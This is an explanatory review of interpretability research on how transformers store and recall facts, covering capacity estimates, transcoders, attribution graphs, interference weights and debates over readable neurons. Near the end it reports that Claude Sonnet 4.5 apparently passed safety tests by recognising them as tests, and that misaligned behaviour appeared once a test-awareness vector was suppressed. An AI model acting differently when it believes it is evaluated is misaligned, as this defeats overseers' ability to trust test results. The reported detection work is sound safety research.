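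One practical advantage of a separate memory is that it can be replaced. Garcia's group trained a one-layer transformer around a frozen MLP that held a table of books and authors, then swapped in an MLP with 10% of the facts changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the modified model scored 0.999 for changing the right facts and nothing else, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the best of the existing editing methods they tried. In the earlier study, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to stop the transformer from keeping facts elsewhere, so they removed the residual connections and fixed the value and output matrices of attention, restrictions that ordinary language models don't have.

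### How much do trained models store?

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024, from experiments with invented facts, that transformers store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Such experiments typically use made-up biographies. In the version in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), each person's details amount to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. At 2 bits per parameter, those details take up about 24 parameters.

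Later estimates are similar or somewhat higher. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random token sequences and measured how much the trained models helped to compress them. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision stored nothing. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 bits per parameter for a small set of extra weights added to Qwen2.5-1.5B, again with random sequences. These experiments measure raw capacity, but not how much of it a model devotes to facts or whether it can retrieve them when asked.

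For real facts, researchers can only compare models' answers. Li tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on obscure facts that can't be worked out from other knowledge. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did not score significantly better than older ones of the same size, although they have become much better at reasoning for their size. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and for these the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use, as we would expect if facts take up room in the weights.

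Capacity in the toy experiments grows in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas accuracy on Li's questions grows only with the logarithm of that number. The two results are compatible because some facts appear in training text far more often than others. Extra capacity goes to increasingly rare facts, so covering each rarer set of facts takes many more parameters.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effect of frequency directly. They asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored each reference for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

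$$\text{quality} = \sigma\left(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19\right)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. By this formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having more than a thousand times as many works on the topic. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

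Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with the idea that stored facts interfere with each other. In their account, frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and facts overlap less in larger models, which have more dimensions. They acknowledge that the data fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The study is observational, covers only references, and uses the number of published works as a stand-in for frequency in the training text. One author co-founded the service that graded the references, though the other authors checked its grades against human ratings.

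### Putting the facts in the subject's vector

The associative memories above treat the subject's vector as an arbitrary label. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (May 2026) asked what happens if training can shape that vector too. Their random facts link each of *N* subjects to one attribute for each of *R* relations. Unlike Nichani's group, they let all relations draw on the same attributes.

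They proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question with vectors of length about $R \log N$. Each subject's embedding consists of $R$ blocks, each containing a code for one of the subject's attributes. The MLP passes on the block for the relation in the prompt and suppresses the others. If the codes are binary, for example, a neuron can do this with the same kind of logical AND that could recognise Michael Jordan from his two names. The neuron is active only if a particular digit in a block is 1 and the prompt asks for that block's relation.

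The MLP's width also grows only with $R \log N$, so the MLP is far too small to hold the *NR* facts. The embedding table holds them instead. It has a row of about $R \log N$ numbers for each of the *N* subjects, so storing the facts takes no fewer weights.

Training produced a similar solution. A one-layer model with trainable embeddings memorised all the facts for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations using vectors of length 128. When the researchers fixed the subjects' embeddings at random values, the model needed vectors of length 512. The trained embeddings looked more like sums of attribute vectors than separate blocks, but a linear map for each relation could still read out the right attribute almost perfectly. With fixed embeddings, the same maps did no better than chance.

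In the most informative test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained model, drew a new set of random facts, and calculated subject embeddings that encoded these facts in the same format as the old ones. Without further training, the MLP reached what they call "substantial accuracy" on the new facts. An MLP that had memorised the old facts could not have done this, so it must have learned a general rule for selecting an attribute.

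### Questions with several steps

A question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of *x*?" is harder, because the wife's attributes are in her vector, not *x*'s. Ravfogel and colleagues constructed three solutions for questions with *k* steps. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Solution | Layers | Length of vectors | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs store the facts | *k* | *k* + log *N* + log *R* | *NR* |
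| Embeddings store the answer to every chain of relations | *k* | *Rᵏ* log *N* + *k* | *Rᵏ* log *N* |
| The model writes out each intermediate answer | 1 | *R* log *N* + *k* | *R* log *N* |

With ten relations and three steps, each subject has 1,000 possible chains, so storing them all in the subject's embedding quickly becomes impractical. Writing out the wife's name avoids this problem because the model can then use her embedding for the next step. Ravfogel's group proved that a model that writes nothing out must trade off the size of its embeddings against the number of its other weights, though the exact limit is uncertain for embeddings of intermediate size.

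They suggest that this helps explain why reasoning before answering improves language models' recall. It can only be part of the explanation, because *Thinking to Recall* found that most of the improvement did not come from breaking questions into steps.

### Do pretrained models use either form?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for readable attributes in five pretrained models with 0.5 to about 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they trained a linear map to predict the unembedding vector of the answer's first token from the vector at the last token of the subject's name. They tested three models on facts that the models knew, from a dataset based on Wikipedia. The right token ranked first out of the whole vocabulary 53–55% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14–18% of the time.

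This shows that many attributes are present in a simple form, but not that the model reads them this way. The signal was much weaker in the input embeddings than in later layers, and was usually strongest 50–80% of the way through the model. Because "Space Needle" has several tokens, earlier layers must assemble the vector that contains "Seattle". The weights in those layers must supply the fact, unless the embeddings of the separate tokens already contained it.

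A real model could therefore use both forms, with something like an associative memory in the early layers to fill in the subject's attributes and a general selection rule in later layers. This would fit Geva and colleagues' three-step account of recall, but nobody has shown that the early MLP layers of a language model work this way.

### What a circuit could explain in each case

Replacing the subject's vector with one that encodes different facts can test whether the MLP stores facts or a general rule for selecting them. If it holds a general rule, it should give the right answer for the new vector. Ablation can't distinguish the two forms, because removing the MLP would destroy recall in both.

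When Ravfogel's group made the vectors too short to hold all the facts, 78–84% of the errors were attributes of the right subject for the wrong relation. We would expect this if all of a subject's attributes share one vector and the model selects the wrong attribute. In models with similar accuracy but fixed random embeddings, only 39% of errors were of this kind.

With geometric recall, a circuit can explain the MLP about as well as it explains an induction head. "Output the attribute for the requested relation" is a short rule that applies to any subject, including one with invented facts. The facts are still a long list, but each subject's vector contains its own facts, and a linear map for each relation can extract them.

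If an MLP is an associative memory, its weights hold the facts, and a circuit that includes the MLP shows where the facts are stored but not what they are. We can still describe the lookup briefly. For a single matrix, anyone who knows the keys and values can calculate $v^{\top} W k$ for every combination and tabulate the results, much as the mathematical framework does for an OV circuit. We can also predict the side effects of an edit. If we change the output for key $k_j$ by adding $\Delta k_j^{\top}$ to the matrix, the output for another key $k_i$ changes by $(k_i \cdot k_j)\,\Delta$, so the facts with the most similar keys change most.

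An associative memory can also be easy to read if it has enough neurons. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, constructed one with vectors at right angles to each other and three neurons for every pair of a subject and a possible answer. Each neuron's weights show which subject, relations or answer it handles. But 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers would require three million neurons, whereas the MLP layers of real models have thousands or tens of thousands. To store many facts in so few neurons, the facts must overlap, so no single weight or neuron belongs to one fact.

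## Can learned features or single neurons make stored facts readable?

If many facts share the same neurons, inspecting neurons one at a time may never separate them. Many researchers have therefore trained a second network to describe an MLP layer in units that are easier to label. Others now argue that this was unnecessary, because most neurons in current models already have one recognisable function. Either kind of unit can show that a model has detected a subject, but showing how the weights produce the answer from that subject is harder.

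### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to produce the same output from the same input. It usually has many more units than the layer has neurons, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few of them at zero on any token. Researchers hope this will make each unit, or feature, stand for one property that a person can recognise.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer *ℓ*, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the estimated MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

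$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output, summed over all layers, plus the penalty for active features.

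The researchers, who work at Anthropic, trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then the company's lightweight commercial model. These are the figures for the largest transcoder of each:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

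When the transcoder replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by including only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, this much disagreement means the transcoder can't replace the MLP layers without some correction.

### Computing a graph for one prompt

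An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen's group tie the substitute to the original model's run on that prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns and the divisors in its normalisation steps.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, keeping the recorded patterns and divisors fixed.
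3. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate.

The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds, so the influence of an earlier feature *s* on the input of a later feature *t* is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

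Here $a_s$ is the activation of *s*, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all paths from the output weights of *s* to the input weights of *t*, either directly along the residual stream or through the OV circuits of attention heads. This is path expansion applied to features instead of tokens. The total input to *t* is the sum of the edges that lead to it.

For example, suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 2.5 and receives these inputs (the numbers are invented):

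| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Error term | | | −0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.1 |

The total exceeds the threshold, so the feature is active. Without the "Texas" feature the total would be 1.1, and without "say a capital" it would be 1.9, so the feature is active only with both inputs. The next step would be to find the edges that lead to "Texas", then repeat this for earlier features until reaching the tokens of the prompt.

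Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm discards the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains a fifth less of the model's behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features, mostly by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

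Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could do this by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In the indirect one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that promote the names of capitals. Both branches led to features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also had a direct positive connection to the Austin ones.

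To test whether the original model works this way, the researchers inhibited groups of features in it by setting each group to a negative multiple of its normal activation, rather than just removing it. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model output other state capitals, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but left the Texas features mostly unchanged. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model output words that weren't capitals.

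In the most convincing test, researchers inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The swap also worked with some places that aren't US states, though these needed a stronger intervention.

The method guarantees some of the agreement between graph and model. The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore give more weight to changes in the model's answers, such as "Sacramento", which the method does not guarantee.

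This is clearly better than a circuit of heads and whole layers at showing which components a model uses. It identifies an intermediate step, "Texas", that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and the swap shows that the answer depends on it.

### Does an edge explain a lookup?

The Dallas graph involves two stored facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. In the substitute model, an edge describes how the lookup works. The Dallas feature adds a vector to the residual stream, and the Texas feature activates because its input weights line up with that vector. We could find this connection in the weights, much like the entry that links "Israel" to "nes".

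A transcoder feature that seems to look up a fact may have no counterpart in the original model, because transcoder features, as Ameisen and colleagues put it, "bridge over" the nonlinearities of the MLP layers. Suppose the original model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" by scrambling the name across thousands of neurons and then matching the result. A transcoder trained on the layer's inputs and outputs could still learn a single feature that is active for Dallas and adds the vector for Texas. A graph built from such features would correctly identify the lookup's input and output but omit how the model performs the lookup.

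The cross-layer design also makes it harder to tell which weights hold a fact. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaced them all with features in layer 1. This graph is easier to read, but it hides a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthen one another. If the original model also uses that process, the cross-layer graph attributes the work of several layers to one early layer.

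The 18-layer model completes the earlier example, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Ameisen's group found one path from "plays" and "sport" that promotes sports in general, and another from the name that promotes basketball. Inhibiting either path had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller one on the other path. This fits the additive account that Chughtai and colleagues proposed for Pythia.

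However, the group found what they call a complex set of mechanisms at the name itself. They put several kinds of feature into one box labelled as Michael Jordan and other celebrities. One, in layer 1, already responds to the token pair "Michael Jordan". Others respond to "Michael", to different celebrities, or to several unrelated things, including one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. The *Fact Finding* team had failed to explain this step in terms of neurons, and the graph mostly labels it without explaining it.

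Addition is an example of a readable lookup. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. When the researchers inhibited the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. They could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled several when they relied on ordinary text alone. Unlike an entry for Michael Jordan, which applies only to him, the entry "6 and 9 give 5" applies to a hundredth of all such sums, or a fiftieth if the order doesn't matter.

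### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One cause is that attention is frozen, so a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It leaves out the induction head's key step, matching the second "Aunt" to the first, which the 2021 framework could already explain.

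The same gap can leave a stored fact out of the graph entirely. Ameisen's group gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The correct answer was B, 1945. The graph traced the output "B" to the "B" in the list of options. It didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that knowledge affected the answer by changing where attention heads attended. The index of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists a July 2025 method that explains attention patterns through pairs of features and adds this information to the graphs.

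Error terms are another cause, because they have no inputs and influence can't be traced back past them. In one typical graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens and the other 39% only to error terms. In the graph for a malware request written with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and nobody could trace why the model refused.

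Graphs also omit inactive features, which can affect whether a model tries to recall anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default when someone asks a question, but features for familiar names suppress them. The crucial feature is therefore missing from the graph for a question about Michael Jordan, so explaining why the model answers it but declines one about the invented "Michael Batkin" requires comparing the two prompts. In at least one case, the model recognised a researcher's name, which suppressed the features for being unable to answer, and then made up the title of a paper.

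Finally, features can be narrower than their labels. No single feature was active on all twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", although many looked like features for saying "during". A fact could be divided in the same way, with one "Texas" feature for law and government and others for different contexts.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the corrected substitute predicts the effects of changing the original model. One layer after a change, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The responses differed more in later layers, especially in size. So when a model assembles a fact over many layers, the early part of a graph is more reliable than its predictions about distant effects.

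### Large weights that do nothing

An attribution graph covers one prompt. The virtual weights between features are the same for every prompt, so they would be a better place to look for what a model has stored. But Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid a problem with these weights.

The problem comes from packing many features into a narrow residual stream. In the clock-face example of superposition, any two arrows have a dot product of −½, even though the features are unrelated. Among millions of features, two may likewise have a large virtual weight just because their directions overlap. If they are never active together, that weight never affects anything, but to anyone reading the weights it would look like a strong connection the model has learned.

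Ameisen's group tried to filter out such connections by multiplying each virtual weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of how often its two features are active together:

$$V_{st}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

The weight between two features gets a score of zero if they are never active at the same time. This scoring made the strongest connections much easier to interpret. But it also removes real inhibition, such as that between the features for familiar names and "can't answer", because two features are never active together if one reliably prevents the other from becoming active.

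In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a transformer small enough to examine in full, with one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with 4,096 transcoder features and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

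Even the memorised spelling of a word can have no single location in a model. In one example, the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Of the three routes to the output, the direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". All three also give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total when the scores are added.

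The largest direct weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight connects two ordinary tokens, so badly chosen features can't be the cause. Turner's group used two measures to separate such weights from useful ones.

Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. If *a* lists the amounts that the weight adds to the logits and *p* the probabilities of the tokens, it is approximately

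$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

where the average runs over the training text. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 50%. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1² = 0.25, which gives an effectiveness of 0.125 on that text. Adding 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.01% gives only 0.00045. A weight three times as large thus has less than a hundredth of the effect, because its target was never a plausible continuation.

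Helpfulness is how much the model's average loss rises when the weight is removed. It is negative for a weight that makes predictions worse, such as the one from "IN" to "utions". Measuring it takes far more computation, since most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

The weight to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same token. The weights to "T" and "E" were the most effective, and both letters are sensible continuations of "IN" in capitals. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were nearly always helpful. Some moderately effective weights were harmful, and the measure couldn't distinguish them from helpful ones.

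Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the model that remains is still large. Turner and colleagues estimated that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99% would require about 45 million. They suspect that a better set of units is needed, because no way of scoring weights is likely to do much better with the current ones.

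Both measures average over the training text, so a weight that matters only for facts about one obscure person will have a tiny score, even if the model can't answer questions about that person without it. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring weights would probably preserve grammar and common word endings and discard rare facts first.

### Training a model to be readable

Training a model with few connections might avoid interference. OpenAI researchers took this approach with the weight-sparse transformers mentioned earlier, which they described in November 2025. After training such a model, they search for the smallest part of it that can still do a given task. According to Turner and colleagues, the researchers found that sparser models are easier to interpret but less capable, and that larger models improve this trade-off.

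The evidence doesn't extend to factual recall. The OpenAI researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on simple choices between two ways of continuing it. These tasks involved programming procedures and conventions, and none required recalling a fact about a person or place. Sparse weights could make factual recall harder, because storing many facts in few parameters seems to require the facts to share weights. The researchers also tried to link a sparse model's internal vectors to those of an ordinary model, so that the sparse model could serve as a readable version of the ordinary one.

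Turner's group report that Drori repeated the experiment and found that some of the resulting circuits were small and interpretable but didn't match the model's computation. Other researchers have applied the same idea to a substitute for the model, training cross-layer transcoders with few connections between features and leaving the original model unchanged.

### The case that neurons are already readable

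In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misdiagnosed the problem. Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, helped find the original examples of polysemantic neurons. His essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, reinterprets those examples and then turns to language models.

The first example of superposition was a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to be spread across neurons for dogs. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from those neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he also found a simpler explanation for the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, which is that it responds to a V shape they share.

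He blames the rest of InceptionV1's confusing neurons on its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. He estimates that 99–100% are interpretable in a model with the same size and training data but later improvements to the design. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger model had several neurons for them.

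Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", where those letters aren't next to each other. Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron combined unrelated things at random.

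Neurons in many current models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs. They don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. An earlier project he started at OpenAI had rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, in an older model and with weaker tools. He warns that the exact figure depends on what counts as one job and how far one looks into weak activations.

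The image results are good evidence that polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. They are weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more separate items. For language models, the evidence comes mainly from the audits and from a more technical companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. They report three main results:

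- Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had either one kind of role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. To find these roles, the researchers traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and how later ones use its output.
- AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron tested. With only the description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing it, and could write text that activated it more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

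These tests are stricter than having people label a few examples, because a wrong description should produce wrong predictions. But a test that uses random text for comparison is fairly easy to pass. The description "sport" might pass even if the neuron responds only to baseball.

### What neurons for people and places show about facts

Some of these neurons correspond to particular subjects. Cammarata describes one for Donald Trump that also activates, more weakly, for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the time. Tigges's group discuss a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

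Neurons like these are evidence that not all knowledge of individual subjects is stored in unreadable mixtures. They resemble the microfeatures in *Fact Finding*, such as "is Michael Jordan", except that each subject has its own neuron. If the *Titanic* neuron's output weights promote "iceberg" or "1912", one could regard it as a readable entry in a key-value memory.

A description of when the neuron is active gives only the key. To connect the neuron to a stored fact, researchers would have to show that its output supplies a particular attribute and that the model uses that output when it answers a question. Neither the detection test nor the simulation test measures this. The range of the neuron's weaker activations also suggests that it responds to a general topic, which could help with many answers about the ship without determining any of them.

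Famous subjects may be exceptions too. A model can't give every minor athlete a separate neuron, and according to Cammarata, a network with too little room uses broader categories. A lesser-known baseball player might then share a neuron with other baseball players. That neuron could easily be labeled "baseball players", but the label wouldn't explain how the model knew that the name belonged to one. The *Fact Finding* team studied a neuron of this kind and couldn't tell whether it looked up the sport or amplified what earlier layers had computed.

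A neuron that activates on the names of baseball players could still pass the prediction tests. The model given the description "baseball players" can predict which names will activate the neuron by using facts stored in its own weights. A short description can therefore be accurate without explaining how the model containing the neuron looks up who plays baseball. One way to avoid this problem would be to train a model on facts about invented people and test whether anyone could read those facts from its neurons.

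### Objections to the Goodfire case

The sparsity result comes from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons per token each model must keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation of a single prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a clear label. The largest Gemma 3 model also needs a much bigger share than the 7.8% in Goodfire's test, which left one always-active expert untouched.

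Linda Linsefors accepts part of Goodfire's view. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that well-trained models compress features by overlapping them in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compression is needed more in the stream and overlap everywhere would cause too much noise. It also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into simpler parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. The essay then addresses how a model without overlap in its neurons could store more facts than it has neurons.

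If she is right, clean neurons still wouldn't give readable connections. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is misleading even though both tokens are clear, because everything between them passes through a crowded residual stream. The same would apply to the connection between a neuron for Dallas and one for Texas. The earlier finding that different prompts for the same task mostly involve different neurons also means that a general description is long even if its parts are simple.

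Other researchers object to how much people have read into the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still know very little about what the neurons compute together.

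### Where the research groups stand

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team would instead work on specific safety problems and judge methods by measurable results. Three of the four people who wrote *Fact Finding* also wrote this post. The team was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own, and listed several obstacles: superposition across layers, self-repair, and persistent errors in learned features. The team also thought that models built to be interpretable were unlikely to become efficient enough for the largest systems.

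The DeepMind team's main example of an alternative to complete reverse-engineering comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and learned features did no better. The DeepMind team concludes that partial understanding can be useful. They don't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, and describe it as one bet among several.

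Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons have more to do with urgency than with technical failure. He says models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people find fewer problems by reading their output, and the team has had to investigate real incidents in which models behaved badly. The change is consistent with what he and his colleagues wrote in 2025, when they called their graphs a stepping stone and expected to replace cross-layer transcoders.

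Goodfire's researchers are more hopeful about understanding whole networks. They want to stop using substitute models and have AI agents run many experiments on the neurons themselves. For stored facts, the result would largely be a catalogue, and the counting argument limits how short it could be. But Tigges and colleagues already trace what activates a neuron and what uses its output, so they could test their approach on facts directly. They could choose a fact, use the neurons' descriptions and connections to predict which neurons the answer depends on and which other facts would change if those neurons were removed, and then remove them to check the predictions.
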